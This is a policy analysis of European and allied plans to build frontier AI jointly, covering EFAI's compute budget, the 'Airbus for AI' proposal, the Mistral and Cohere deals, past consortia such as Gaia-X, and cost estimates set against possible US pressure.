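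EFAI looks like a delayed version of the European Frontier AI Initiative, which France, Germany and the Commission had planned to launch in the first quarter of 2026. The initials are the same, but "Future" has replaced "Frontier". CFG welcomed the earlier plan, which was meant to create the best-funded non-profit frontier AI initiative in the world and produce "more reliable" models. The new name suits a laboratory that will look for different methods instead of trying to catch up with American companies.

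The private pledges average €160 million a year. If a researcher costs €400,000 a year with overheads, that would pay for 400 people and nothing else. This is a substantial sum for a research institute, but Mistral raised almost four times the five-year total in one funding round. Adding the public computing time, valued at €2 an hour, brings EFAI's funding to about €360 million a year, roughly a thirtieth of what CFG proposed in 2024.

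Backers also do not always pay what they pledge. OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory with $1 billion in pledges, but says it received only about $135 million in donations. In 2019 it created a profit-making arm to raise the money it needed for computing. This is only one case, and EFAI's backers may have signed firmer commitments. But if they paid the same share of their pledges, the laboratory would get about €108 million over five years. It would also be tempted to create a profit-making arm, as OpenAI did, if one of its projects began to work and needed a much larger cluster.

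EFAI's advisory committee includes Piotr Sankowski, head of the Polish research institute IDEAS, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026). Advisers can judge which projects are promising, but someone else must have the authority to stop a French project, for example, and give its computing time to a Finnish one. Otherwise, the founders will tend to divide computing time by country. Spain, which has one of Europe's largest public supercomputers, is not among EFAI's founders.

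### How far do 100 million hours go?

The seven countries would provide 100 million GPU-hours a year, according to Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026). A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one AI chip. Le Fil IA is a French news site where AI agents publish articles without a person reading them first, so the governments would need to confirm the figure. It is plausible, however, because JUPITER alone could supply twice as many hours.

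A year has 8,760 hours, so the allocation is equivalent to

100,000,000 / 8,760 ≈ 11,400 chips

running all year without a break. That is about a ninth of a gigafactory with 100,000 chips. The table compares EFAI's yearly hours with other uses of computing power, counting every chip as one of the H100 class.

| Use | Chip-hours | EFAI's yearly hours as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run of DeepSeek V3 | 2.8 million | 36 times as many |
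| All of JUPITER for a year | 210 million | 48% |
| 100,000 chips for 90 days | 216 million | 46% |
| A gigafactory with 100,000 chips for a year | 876 million | 11% |
| OpenAI's Abilene campus at full size for a year | 12.3 billion | 0.8% |

At full size, the Texas campus could do a year of EFAI's computing in about three days. But EFAI's 11,400 H100-class chips have roughly the same computing power as the cluster on which Mistral trained Large 4, so EFAI could train a model of that size.

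The type of chip could change these comparisons considerably. The Italian supercomputer Leonardo uses Nvidia's older A100 chips, which do about a third as much work per hour as an H100. The allocation would equal fewer than 4,000 H100s if all the hours were on A100s, and about 83,000, by EuroHPC's conversion, if they were all on Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips. EFAI will probably get mostly older chips at first, because those are what public computing centres already have.

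Another way to measure the allocation is by the number of arithmetic operations it could perform. Developers estimate the operations needed to train a model with a simple formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters the model uses for each fragment of text, and D is the number of fragments it learns from. DeepSeek V3 used 37 billion parameters per fragment and learned from 14.8 trillion fragments, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. At the same efficiency, EFAI's yearly hours would allow about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4, the leading model of early 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵ operations. EFAI could thus train six models on the scale of GPT-4 each year, or one six times larger, if it had all its chips in one place.

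EFAI's chips may not all be in one place. If six national computing centres provided equal shares, each would offer about 1,900 chips. This would suit dozens of medium-sized experiments, but a single large training run would be slow and awkward across centres as far apart as Finland and Italy. CERN avoided this problem by building one machine. EFAI could avoid it by asking for most of its computing hours to be on JUPITER, but that would take almost half of the machine away from climate researchers, chemists and other users.

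### Could a new architecture close the gap?

EFAI plans to study new architectures, the basic designs for how a model's parts pass information to one another. Nearly all leading language models are versions of the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. One alternative, according to Le Fil IA, is a model of the physical world. It learns to predict what will happen in a scene, such as where a cup will end up if a robot pushes it, rather than the next fragment of text.

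This is a reasonable strategy for a laboratory with little money. According to CFG, the cost of developing a frontier model grows 3.5-fold every year. At that rate it will grow 150-fold in four years, while EFAI's private funding stays about the same. Any plan to match American companies on scale would fail within a year or two. Profit-making laboratories also have less reason to try designs that will probably not work, though some still do. Google DeepMind builds world models too, and Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has founded a company in Paris to do the same.

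EFAI could run 20 projects at a time, each with 5 million chip-hours a year, almost twice what DeepSeek used for V3's final run. If each project lasted a year, the laboratory could run 100 in five years. If each had a 2% chance of producing a major advance, the chance of at least one would be 87%, but at 0.2% per project it would be only 18%. Nobody knows which chance per project is closer to the truth, so we can't confidently predict whether the laboratory would succeed.

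European researchers have made such advances before, sometimes very cheaply. Björn Ommer's group at the University of Munich helped to develop latent diffusion, which reduces the computing needed to generate images by working on a compressed version of the picture. Latent diffusion became the basis of Stable Diffusion, a very widely used image generator released in 2022. Stability AI, a company in London, paid for the training, which took about 150,000 chip-hours. EFAI could afford more than 600 projects of that size every year. Some of the researchers later founded Black Forest Labs, an AI company in Freiburg, so part of the commercial benefit stayed in Europe.

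Other inventions benefited American companies more. Sepp Hochreiter in Munich and Jürgen Schmidhuber in Lugano published the LSTM, a network that can remember earlier parts of a long sequence, in 1997. In the 2010s Google and Apple used it in speech recognition for hundreds of millions of customers. Google in turn published the transformer, and OpenAI built GPT on it. The company that gains most from a published idea is often the one with the chips and customers to use it on a large scale.

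If a new architecture needed only 1/m of the usual computing power to reach the same quality, EFAI's 11,400 chips would do the work of 11,400 × m chips running a current architecture. To equal a cluster of 100,000 chips, m would have to be about 9, and to equal the Abilene campus, about 120. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the transformer had improved efficiency by between 3 and 46 times. An invention as good as the transformer might therefore bring EFAI level with a gigafactory, but not with OpenAI's Abilene campus.

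The advantage would also last only until others adopted the same architecture. Once OpenAI did, both sides would multiply their computing power by m, and the original gap would return. EFAI could keep its best results secret for a time, but secrecy would conflict with its open, non-profit character and require the security measures described above. Even then, a rival who knew a better design existed would have a good idea of where to look.

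A new architecture would help Europe more in fields where computing power is not the main obstacle. A model of the physical world needs data from robots, machine tools and factories, and European manufacturers have a lot of it. This data could give them an advantage even if the method were public, because an American laboratory could copy the design but not the measurements from a German production line. In *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität*, Glauner, Ommer and colleagues (2026) similarly thought that Europe has the best chance of catching up in specific applications.

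If an EFAI project produces a better general-purpose model, the laboratory will quickly need a much larger cluster to prove that the model is better. Designs that work well at small sizes often lose their advantage at large ones, so investors will want to see a big training run. The gigafactories could host that run, but their contracts do not guarantee a large undivided block of chips. The seven governments could reserve such a block for EFAI in advance, which would probably help it more than a somewhat larger research budget. Otherwise, its researchers may have to rent the chips from an American hyperscaler or take the idea to a company that already has them.

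## Can companies from different countries and industries build AI together?

Companies from several countries can build AI together, but such projects rarely work unless somebody has the authority to make decisions and customers want the result. The usual model is Airbus, which France, Germany, Britain and Spain used to challenge American aircraft makers. Europe's failures include the cloud project Gaia-X and a joint fighter jet. In December 2026, eight large European companies pledged to cooperate on AI, but news reports mention no budget or deadline for their projects.

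### The "Airbus for AI" proposal

In August 2025, Tan and colleagues proposed a Public AI Company that would combine the efforts of middle powers such as Canada, France, Germany, Japan and the UK. Each country would choose a "national entity" to take part. This entity could be a private company such as Mistral or Canada's Cohere, a public laboratory such as the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, or a new partnership between government and business.

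The members would share the most expensive work, which is pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They would also share computing power, a brand and a single API. Each national entity would then adapt the shared model to local languages and run it in local data centres. The proposal compares these entities to national airlines, which all fly Airbus planes but own and operate them separately. The Ghent hospital could buy from a Belgian entity, which could keep running its own copy if the partnership broke up.

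The proposal leaves open who would own the company. The members could merge, form a cooperative like Visa in its early years, or keep more independence in a federation. Governments could also buy shares. Tan and colleagues want to start with four laboratories instead of twenty, avoid permanent national quotas, and agree in advance to close the company if it misses its targets.

The company would start with existing open models and eventually build frontier models. Ten people could reportedly produce a first version of the service in three months with 100,000 chip-hours, at a cost of about $150,000. That is less than 4% of the chip-hours used in DeepSeek V3's final run, which is enough to adapt a model but not to train a competitive one.

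Income would come from customers who pay for using the API, and governments could promise purchases in advance. A national entity could also operate as a public utility. A regulator typically lets a water company earn enough each year to cover its costs and a fixed return on its pipes:

R = rB + D + O

R is the permitted revenue, B the value of the equipment, r the permitted rate of return, D the yearly loss in the equipment's value and O the running costs. Take the €5 billion cluster from the earlier example, with running costs of €250 million and a return of 8%. If it lasted 30 years, as pipes do, R would be about €820 million in the first year. The proposal suggests writing AI equipment off in two or three years. With a three-year write-off, R in the first year would be €2.3 billion, or €77 for each of 30 million customers before the cost of answering their questions. Households can switch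 to ChatGPT in a minute, which they can't easily do with a water company, so the regulator could set a price without being certain that enough people would pay it.

The largest American technology companies have nearly tripled their spending in two years, which goes against one of the proposal's assumptions. Tan and colleagues thought that private money for frontier training had begun to taper off, which would leave an opening for a public company.

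### How Airbus began

In 1967 France, Germany and Britain agreed to develop the A300, a large airliner for busy short routes. The British government left in 1969 because it doubted that the plane would sell, but the British company Hawker Siddeley stayed and made the wings. The French and German partners set up Airbus Industrie in 1970. Spain's CASA joined in 1971 and British Aerospace in 1979.

At Airbus, France built the cockpit and did final assembly, Germany built most of the fuselage, Britain the wings and Spain the tail. This kept jobs and expertise in every country, so each government had a reason to keep paying. Airbus Industrie coordinated the work and sold the planes, but owned almost no factories.

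Governments lent Airbus much of the cost of developing its planes, and it repaid them through a charge on every plane it sold. If a government lends €3 billion and receives €5 million per plane, it recovers the money after 600 sales, ignoring interest. If the plane sells badly, taxpayers bear the loss. The United States considered this "launch aid" an unfair subsidy, because a bank would have charged more for the risk. In 2019, after 15 years of litigation, the World Trade Organization allowed American tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year. It later allowed the EU to retaliate for American subsidies to Boeing.

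Airbus came close to failing. The A300 entered service in 1974 with Air France, but by 1976 Airbus had almost stopped winning orders. In 1977 it lent four planes to the American airline Eastern for six months, practically for free, and Eastern then ordered 23. Airbus took about two decades to make a profit.

Public money and shared work alone were not enough. Britain and France also built Concorde together in those years, with generous public funding, but it used so much fuel that only their own state airlines bought it. The A300 was cheap to run and could carry far more people than other twin-engine planes, and Boeing had nothing similar.

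Airbus also bought a crucial part from the United States when the partners gave up a planned Rolls-Royce engine for the A300 and used one from General Electric. This was a sensible commercial choice, but Airbus's use of American parts still gives the US government some control over its sales. In 2018 it revoked the licences that Airbus needed to sell about 100 airliners to Iran. A European AI company using Nvidia chips could likewise be very successful without being fully autonomous.

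### Planes last for decades, AI models for months

Airbus has been delivering A320-family aircraft since 1988. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November. Suppose a product costs €1 billion to develop. If it sells for 35 years, it must earn an average of €2.4 million a month after production costs to recover that sum. If it stays competitive for only six months, it must earn €167 million a month, more than five times Mistral's total revenue in February 2026.

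This comparison is a little unfair to AI, because a new model reuses the chips, staff, software and customers of the last one. A laboratory that releases a series of models is a closer equivalent to an aircraft programme. Governments could lend money to the laboratory and take a share of its revenue until it repaid them. But the partners would have to agree on a new direction several times a year, while Airbus's partners had to agree on a new plane only every few years.

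Airbus also had few customers, many of them government-owned airlines. Tan and colleagues accept that the AI market is far more scattered, which makes it harder for governments to guarantee demand. They also point out that nobody in 1965 could copy a Boeing 707, whereas anyone can now download a good open-weight model. Open-weight models help a new AI company get started, but they give its customers a free alternative.

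Dividing the work is harder in AI than in aircraft manufacturing in one way, because a factory in Wales can make a wing and send it to Toulouse, but the chips that train a model need to be in one place. It is easier in another way, because partners can share a general model and then train separate copies on their own secret data. For example, BMW could adapt a shared model to its crash tests without showing the results to Renault.

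### ASML's stake in Mistral

ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral's September 2025 funding round, about three quarters of the total. It received around 11% of the company and a seat on its strategic committee. Unless ASML has bought more shares since then, Mistral's 2026 funding round has reduced ASML's stake to just under 10%, worth about €2 billion. The two companies also agreed to use Mistral's models in ASML's products, research and operations.

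The arrangement between Mistral and ASML is much simpler than Airbus. Mistral decides what to train, and ASML is an investor and customer that does not sell competing models. No government had to approve a division of work. But while ASML can spend a billion euros on a useful supplier, its shareholders would be very unlikely to let it cover a frontier laboratory's losses for twenty years, as governments did for Airbus.

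In August 2026 ASML became one of the early customers for Mistral's new data centres. *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ASML, the travel technology company Amadeus, the consultancy Capgemini, the French public investor Caisse des Dépôts and the shipping company CMA CGM bought multi-year units of the planned capacity. The full gigawatt would be slightly more than the 930 megawatts required of all seven EU gigafactories together.

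Airlines similarly order planes before the manufacturer builds them, and banks lend more readily against such orders. Mistral's customers take the risk that it builds late or that its chips become outdated. Governments could also order in advance. In September the French and Dutch governments called for "instruments that create predictable European demand" in a statement published by the Government of the Netherlands.

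### The Cohere–Aleph Alpha deal

In April 2026 Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI models to businesses, agreed to combine with Aleph Alpha of Heidelberg. Cohere's shareholders would reportedly own about 90% of the combined company, so the deal was effectively a takeover. Schwarz Group, Lidl's owner and a major investor in Aleph Alpha, promised around €500 million in financing.

Aleph Alpha was once Germany's main hope for a large language model. In 2023 it announced over $500 million in funding from a group that included Schwarz, Bosch and SAP. But only about €110 million of this was reportedly ordinary investment, and much of the rest was research funding and promised orders. Despite its industrial backers, the company did not produce a competitive model. In 2024 it stopped competing on general-purpose models and concentrated on helping businesses and public authorities use AI.

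A merger avoids the main weakness of a consortium because one management can close duplicate projects, but it reduces Germany's control. Under the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, a service from a company with Canadian owners could reach the third assurance level only if the Commission recognised Canada, and could not reach the fourth. However, Aleph Alpha on its own was unlikely to give German ministries a strong model at any assurance level.

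### OpenEuroLLM and Apertus

OpenEuroLLM is a publicly funded project to build open models for all the EU's official languages and several others. It began in February 2025 with 20 universities, companies and computing centres and a three-year budget of €37.4 million, excluding computing time on EuroHPC's machines. That averages about €620,000 a year for each member. One of its two leaders came from Silo, which AMD had bought.

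In 2025 OpenEuroLLM and a related project, HPLT, released 38 test models, mostly for one language each. Each model had about 2 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion fragments of text. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, training all 38 took about 5 × 10²² operations, or a quarter of one percent of the estimate for GPT-4. The models are meant for comparing training data, and OpenEuroLLM runs until early 2028, so they are a poor guide to the quality of its final models. Tan and colleagues doubt that such consortia can compete, because a competitor needs a focused product and "not 20 separate research agendas".

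The Swiss model Apertus came from a smaller group with one large machine. The universities ETH Zurich and EPFL developed it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion fragments of text in more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh. Training used up to 4,096 Nvidia chips and about 6 million chip-hours, which would cost about €12 million at €2 per chip-hour.

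| | Apertus 70B | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | September 2025 | December 2024 | March 2023 |
| Training operations | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁵ (estimate) |

On general language tests, Apertus came close to a model of the same size and with about the same amount of training that Meta had released more than a year earlier. That was a good result for a public team. But Apertus was weaker at mathematics and programming, and the best closed models were already far ahead of it when it was released.

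DeepSeek V3 was much stronger than Apertus, although its final training run used only about half as many operations. DeepSeek's developers had more experience and a more efficient design. The Swiss team behind Apertus also accepted restrictions that most companies avoid. It published its training data and methods, and excluded websites whose owners had asked AI developers not to use them. These restrictions may matter more than a high mathematics score to a public archive that must be able to explain where its model came from.

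Apertus shows that public institutions can train a respectable model when a small group controls a large computer. But it was a project from a single country, so it provides little evidence about whether 20 organisations in different countries could do the same.

### What did the eight companies promise?

On 2 December 2026, French president Emmanuel Macron and Dutch prime minister Rob Jetten hosted a summit in Paris for eight companies: Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens. Élysée's *Sommet des Tech Creators* (2026) states that the summit aimed to expand European technology through concrete projects. The table shows the projects listed in Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*.

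| Companies | Project |
|---|---|
| Mistral and ASML | European computing capacity for advanced AI models |
| BMW, Siemens, Airbus and ASML | Large design centres for AI chips in cars, aircraft and robots |
| Airbus and Mistral | AI for developing the next generation of low-emission aircraft |
| BMW, Mistral and Siemens | AI models for designing vehicles, testing them and simulating their safety |

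The report names no project for Ericsson, Nokia or SAP. Income Magazine's *Opt giganți industriali europeni s-au angajat la Paris în proiecte* adds that the aircraft project covers certification and production as well as design. *Europäische Industrie plant gemeinsamen KI-Chipentwickler für Luftfahrt*, from the trade publication airliners.de, describes the chip plan as a joint chip developer, which could mean a new company.

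Only the Mistral–ASML project directly concerns frontier models, and it may overlap with the capacity ASML agreed to buy in August. The other projects apply AI to products the companies already make. This is probably wise, because they have their own data and customers in those fields. Chips for cars and robots also do not always need the most advanced factories, so Europe might be able to make some of them itself.

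The companies pledged to cooperate, but the news reports describe no contract and no penalty for leaving. The joint document, Élysée's *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (2026), has sections on "conditions for success" and "a joint call for action", so it is at least partly a request to governments. *Europa reivindica su papel en la inteligencia artificial* (González, 2026) reports that large companies wanted faster bureaucracy and more resources for technological infrastructure. Some of the projects may well have contracts, as ASML's investment in Mistral does, but the pledge is not evidence of that.

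The French presidency said that the eight companies' projects could add up to €150 billion a year to European GDP by 2030–2035. Yehaiten's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) points out that this is a projection, not an achieved result. The summary of Euronews' *Eight European groups agree in Paris to collaborate* (2026) says the projects "may yield up to 150 billion euros a year", which a reader could mistake for the companies' income.

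€150 billion is about 0.8% of the EU's GDP and more than a third of the eight companies' combined annual sales of roughly €400 billion. Most of the gain would have to come from other businesses that used the new technology. The news reports do not explain the calculation, and the French government had an interest in a large number, so the figure is best treated as an optimistic upper limit.

About 80 other companies presented around 30 projects worth over €3 billion in total, an average of roughly €100 million per project. This is the only sum reported for actual projects.

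### Alliances that mostly lobby

All eight companies except BMW had already formed a group, the European Tech Creators, in May 2026, according to Airbus (2026). Their joint article, *Europe's Tech Creators' Wake-Up Call*, blames Europe's loss of competitiveness on "a crisis largely of our own making". According to The Next Web's *Europe's biggest tech CEOs have formed a standing lobby group*, the group has direct access to von der Leyen and wants less regulation, easier mergers and a completed single market. Critics object to companies being so close to their regulators.

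Some of these requests are reasonable. A unified market would help any European developer reach enough customers. But lobbying together is much easier than building together, because companies can lobby without sharing secrets or deciding who leads.

Similar announcements have become common. In February 2025, more than 60 companies launched an "EU AI Champions" initiative, according to Eunews (2025). SpaceDaily reported that companies presented 18 partnerships worth €1 billion at a European summit that November, including one between SAP and Mistral. Airbus also helped found the European Sovereign Tech Industry Alliance that month. A company can join many alliances while spending little, so membership is weak evidence that it will fund a joint product.

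### Why Gaia-X disappointed

Germany and France presented Gaia-X in 2019 and 2020 as a project to set common rules, so that customers could combine services from different providers and move their data between them. Politicians often described it as Europe's answer to Amazon and Microsoft, but it was never going to run a large cloud.

The association soon had more than 300 members, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google and the Chinese company Huawei. The foreign companies could not join its board but could take part in its working groups. The French provider Scaleway left in 2021, complaining about the foreign companies' influence. European providers also disagreed among themselves. Rules that make it easy to switch provider help small companies win customers from large ones.

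Gaia-X produced technical specifications and quality labels, and supported some data-sharing networks, including one for the car industry. This work has some uses, but Gaia-X did not sell cloud services to customers such as hospitals, so its members could not learn from sales which of their ideas were worth pursuing. Tan and colleagues cite Gaia-X as a political project that was commercially inefficient.

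### Why the joint fighter failed

France and Germany began planning a joint fighter jet in 2017, and Spain joined two years later. The plane was the centre of a wider programme that included drones and a shared data network and might have cost around €100 billion. The French company Dassault was supposed to lead work on the fighter, while Airbus represented Germany and Spain.

Dassault wanted to choose suppliers and make design decisions itself, because it had built complete fighters before and would be blamed for a bad one. Airbus objected that a leader with such powers would reduce its German and Spanish factories to subcontractors. But if each country had an equal say, Airbus would represent two of the three and could outvote Dassault, which was supposed to lead.

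The partners also disagreed about technology. Germany did not want to pay for a plane that it could not modify or repair without France, and Dassault did not want to hand over knowledge from decades of work to a possible competitor. Both positions were reasonable. The governments also had different needs, since France wanted a plane that could carry its nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier. The partners abandoned the joint fighter in 2026 over leadership and technology transfer. In 1985 France had left the Eurofighter project after a similar quarrel, and Dassault built the Rafale instead.

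A Public AI Company could easily have the same dispute. Much of Mistral's value lies in what its researchers know about training models. If Mistral and Cohere trained a model together, each would reveal its best methods to a competitor. Mistral would also ask why it should take instructions from a committee that had never built a comparable model.

### What did Airbus have that the others lacked?

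| Project | Who could settle a dispute? | Did the partners compete in the main work? | Who had agreed to buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus in the 1970s | A small central management, within limits set by the partners | Less than before, as each built a different part | Air France, then other airlines |
| Gaia-X | Nobody had enough authority | Yes | Nobody, as it had no main product |
| Joint fighter | The partners disagreed about this | Yes | No firm orders, but three air forces needed planes |
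| Mistral's data centres | Mistral | No | ASML and four others |

The fighter had obvious customers and still failed, so demand is not enough. Concorde had a finished product and committed governments but hardly any buyers. Airbus had a plane that airlines wanted, partners with separate jobs, managers who could choose an American engine over a British one for commercial reasons, and governments that kept lending through several bad years. A handful of cases is too few to establish which of these conditions mattered most.

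The "Airbus for AI" proposal adopts most of these conditions but rejects permanent national quotas. This should make the company more efficient, but it removes one reason governments stayed loyal to Airbus. If a French laboratory did all the pre-training, a German minister would want to know what Germany was getting for its money. A promise of local data centres and some of the later training might be enough, though the fighter dispute suggests that ministers care a lot about who gets the most advanced work.

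Governments could help most by becoming customers. In the earlier example, a developer with one large cluster needed 30 million users paying €100 a year to break even. Public bodies in the EU employ more than 30 million people, so buying each of them a subscription would provide roughly the necessary revenue, about €3 billion a year. But many of these employees have little use for a chatbot, and their offices often already have contracts with American companies. The 27 governments would also have to choose the same model, and at least some of them would be choosing a foreign company over their own.

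## Should the collaboration reach beyond Europe?

Partners outside Europe could contribute money, researchers and, in South Korea's case, the memory chips that Europe does not make. But each extra government is another that Washington could win over with a separate deal. Canada is already joining European projects, and Europe has little to lose by encouraging it. Britain, Japan and South Korea depend more on good relations with the United States, so a plan that needs all three would probably fail for now.

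### The blueprint's argument

In November 2025, 29 researchers and policy experts from organisations including the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the Paris Peace Forum published a blueprint for a frontier model that middle powers would build jointly. They argue that adopting American or Chinese AI makes a country dependent on it, but avoiding it leaves the country behind economically and militarily.

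They argue for pooling money because training is a fixed cost. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a shorter article on the same proposal, compares the model to a book that countries write together and then print for themselves.

The blueprint assumes that members can gather enough chips, first from public supercomputers and later from the EU's gigafactories, and that they can attract researchers. The figure of 87 top researchers with ties to other countries comes from Google Scholar's list of the most-cited people in machine learning. The blueprint aims to "call home" many of them with good salaries and a public mission. It notes that Meta had plenty of chips and data but struggled to reach the frontier, partly because it had too few leading researchers. Meta was reportedly offering some top researchers tens of millions of dollars, so a good salary may not be enough.

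Data is a smaller problem, because most of what developers train on is public. The main expense is paying experts to label and correct examples, and members could share that cost. Some companies might also contribute private data.

Since the partners could not match American spending, they would run many small experiments and a few large training runs. They would aim for models reliable enough for businesses and public services that hesitate to use today's models. The project would have only a few main sites, fewer than one per member, so that its best researchers could work together. Appointed managers would run it under the governments' supervision. Countries could join as founders or as research partners.

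The work could start on rented chips and move to the members' own data centres as they opened. The blueprint argues that even a failed attempt would leave Europe and its partners with trained researchers, good data and useful buildings. It would, but a government could get all three separately for much less money.

### Is there enough computing power?

The blueprint's timetable for European computing power has already slipped.

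| | Blueprint, November 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice Recoque supercomputer | 2026 | 2027 |
| Gigafactories | Five by 2027 | Up to seven, from about mid-2028 at the earliest |
| Size of each | More than 100,000 advanced chips | At least 75,000 or 100,000 H100-equivalents |
| EU money | Over €20 billion | About €1 billion committed |

If all seven gigafactories opened at their minimum size and trained only one model for 90 days, at DeepSeek V3's efficiency they could perform about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations, more than 70 times the estimate for GPT-4. That would be enough to train a serious model. But the sites would be in seven countries, their private owners would have to turn away all other customers, and the run would be unlikely to begin before the end of 2028.

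Spending on frontier clusters has grown faster than the blueprint predicted. It projected that the most expensive cluster would cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028. At the €50,000 per chip used in earlier examples, the chips for OpenAI's Abilene campus would cost about €20 billion. Anthropic reportedly pays its competitor xAI $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, to rent a cluster. However, the blueprint described its projections as unreliable and listed several higher ones.

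Including countries outside the EU would probably still leave a coalition with far less computing power than the United States. In the Epoch AI data that the blueprint used, the other G7 countries (Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan) had 79,000 H100-equivalents in total, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States. The data miss most of the world's chips, but they suggest that the six countries had about 7% of the American total. A coalition would therefore have to buy most of its computing power new.

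### A $500 billion company

*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) estimates what strategic autonomy in frontier AI might cost. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote the essay just after the US government shut down Fable 5. The likely founders of the collaboration are the EU, Canada and Australia. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea could be relied on to join, but would let them in later.

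The project would work like a private AI company. About seven exceptional researchers would lead it, and each government would appoint a senior "project czar" to work with them but not make technical decisions. The project would buy firms such as Mistral and Cohere for their staff and technology but not keep their management or brands, because these firms have not reached the frontier.

| Item | Cost over four years |
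|---|---|
| 3 million Blackwell-class chips in data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Energy subsidies and other payments to keep voters on side | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Renting chips and taking over public supercomputers | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| American AI agents to write code until the project has its own | $3 billion |

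The items add up to roughly $500 billion. Leicht offers them as order-of-magnitude guesses, and some are clearly off. For example, he allows $10 billion for 150 senior researchers at $5–8 million a year each, but four years of those salaries would cost $3–5 billion. He also allows $3 billion for electricity, but the data centres would draw 5–6 gigawatts, which would cost almost €5 billion a year at Finnish prices. Neither error changes the total much.

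The project would cost $125 billion a year, around half a percent of the combined GDP of the EU, Canada and Australia. They could afford that, but it is about 300 times EFAI's annual funding. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft will invest about as much in eight months as the project would cost in four years. Leicht thinks the project could manage with less because it would not have to serve billions of users while catching up.

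The two plans differ most over method. The blueprint looks for new approaches that need less computing power. Leicht would copy what already works, because a finance minister can see what it is likely to produce and because an American laboratory with far more chips would probably find any better approach first. He also rejects the blueprint's view that partial success would be worthwhile. He thinks that if the model did not reach the frontier, governments would have spent hundreds of billions and still depend on Washington for the models that matter.

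### Why bargain with Washington first?

Leicht nevertheless treats the project as a last resort that makes sense only if frontier models give their owners a decisive advantage and the United States cannot be trusted to share them. Otherwise, importing American models is much cheaper. He would therefore first offer to host American data centres in return for guaranteed access, and build up industries that the American AI companies need. He told Reed (2026) in an interview that probably no treasury would happily pay its share of the project today.

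Leicht estimates that the price of the alternative to an access deal rises by about $100 billion for every six months of delay, so by his reckoning it is already near $600 billion. If Europe tried an access deal first and took two years to find that it did not work, the alternative would cost about $400 billion more. Washington would also be most tempted to break a deal when US models were furthest ahead, which is when Europe would find it hardest to catch up.

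But starting immediately could provoke the United States. Washington could refuse to license the chips, or could stop American companies from selling coding agents to the project. Leading labs already use these agents for much of their work, so a team without them would fall further behind. Leicht also expects pressure in unrelated areas, such as tariffs, intelligence sharing and support for Ukraine. Brookings adds that Washington could restrict what customers do with American cloud services, or use Section 232, a law that allows trade restrictions on national-security grounds.

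In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI. According to Brookings, the draft told them they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with those of the United States. The immediate target was a new Chinese-led AI organisation, which Kazakhstan had joined after signing up to Pax Silica. But the draft does not mention China, so officials could apply the same wording to a European–Canadian model. Reuters could not find out whether officials would send the letter, so the draft is weak evidence of American policy.

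Leicht calls his defence a "coercion shield". If Washington blocked the project's chips, its members would hold back lithography machines and raw materials that American AI companies need. Nvidia would then have a strong reason to lobby for the project, since it wants both its supplies and another large customer. This threat is more believable than using ASML to demand better models, because the United States would only have to keep selling. American control over ASML's exports would still be an obstacle. Withholding memory chips would hurt most, but they come mainly from South Korea, which Leicht does not expect to join at the start.

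### What governments have agreed so far

Canada and Germany launched the Sovereign Technology Alliance in Munich on 14 February 2026. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) promises less dependence on foreign technology and cooperation on computing infrastructure, research and skills. It does not mention a budget or a joint model.

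In September, the Canadian and German governments followed up by committing up to C$300 million to LawZero, a Canadian non-profit that works on AI that is safe by design (LawZero, 2026). Its founder, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the blueprint's 29 contributors. LawZero will open an office in Berlin and set up a computing partnership in Canada, according to *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026). The funding is generous for a research group, but it is less than 0.05% of Leicht's budget. The two governments have also backed Cohere after its merger with Aleph Alpha, according to *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada’s international AI partnerships* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2026).

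Canada has gone furthest in looking for European partners. It issued a similar statement with Norway, and in November its AI minister, Evan Solomon, met French and Dutch ministers and Switzerland's federal chancellor in Berlin. On 30 October it joined EuroHPC, so Canadian researchers can now use European supercomputers, according to EuroHPC JU's *Canada Becomes the 39th Participating State of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking* (2026). Canada also plans to buy up to twelve submarines of a German–Norwegian design, as Novak (2026) reports in *Stronger together*. Governments that need each other for decades of submarine maintenance have more reason to keep their other promises, including those on AI.

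Japan is building its own capacity with American hardware. Its Noetra project, which has 44 investors, is developing models for robots and factories. It plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips, equivalent to about 200,000 H100s by EuroHPC's conversion and twice the minimum for a large EU gigafactory. In South Korea, several domestic groups are competing for public support. Japan, South Korea and Britain have all signed Pax Silica. Britain responded to the June shutdown by asking Washington for an exemption.

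Brookings suggests starting small, with a few governments and companies funding a first joint project around Noetra and promising to buy the results. That is easier than founding a $500 billion company, and Japan would not have to give up its national project to take part.

### How Project Tapestry trains one model in several places

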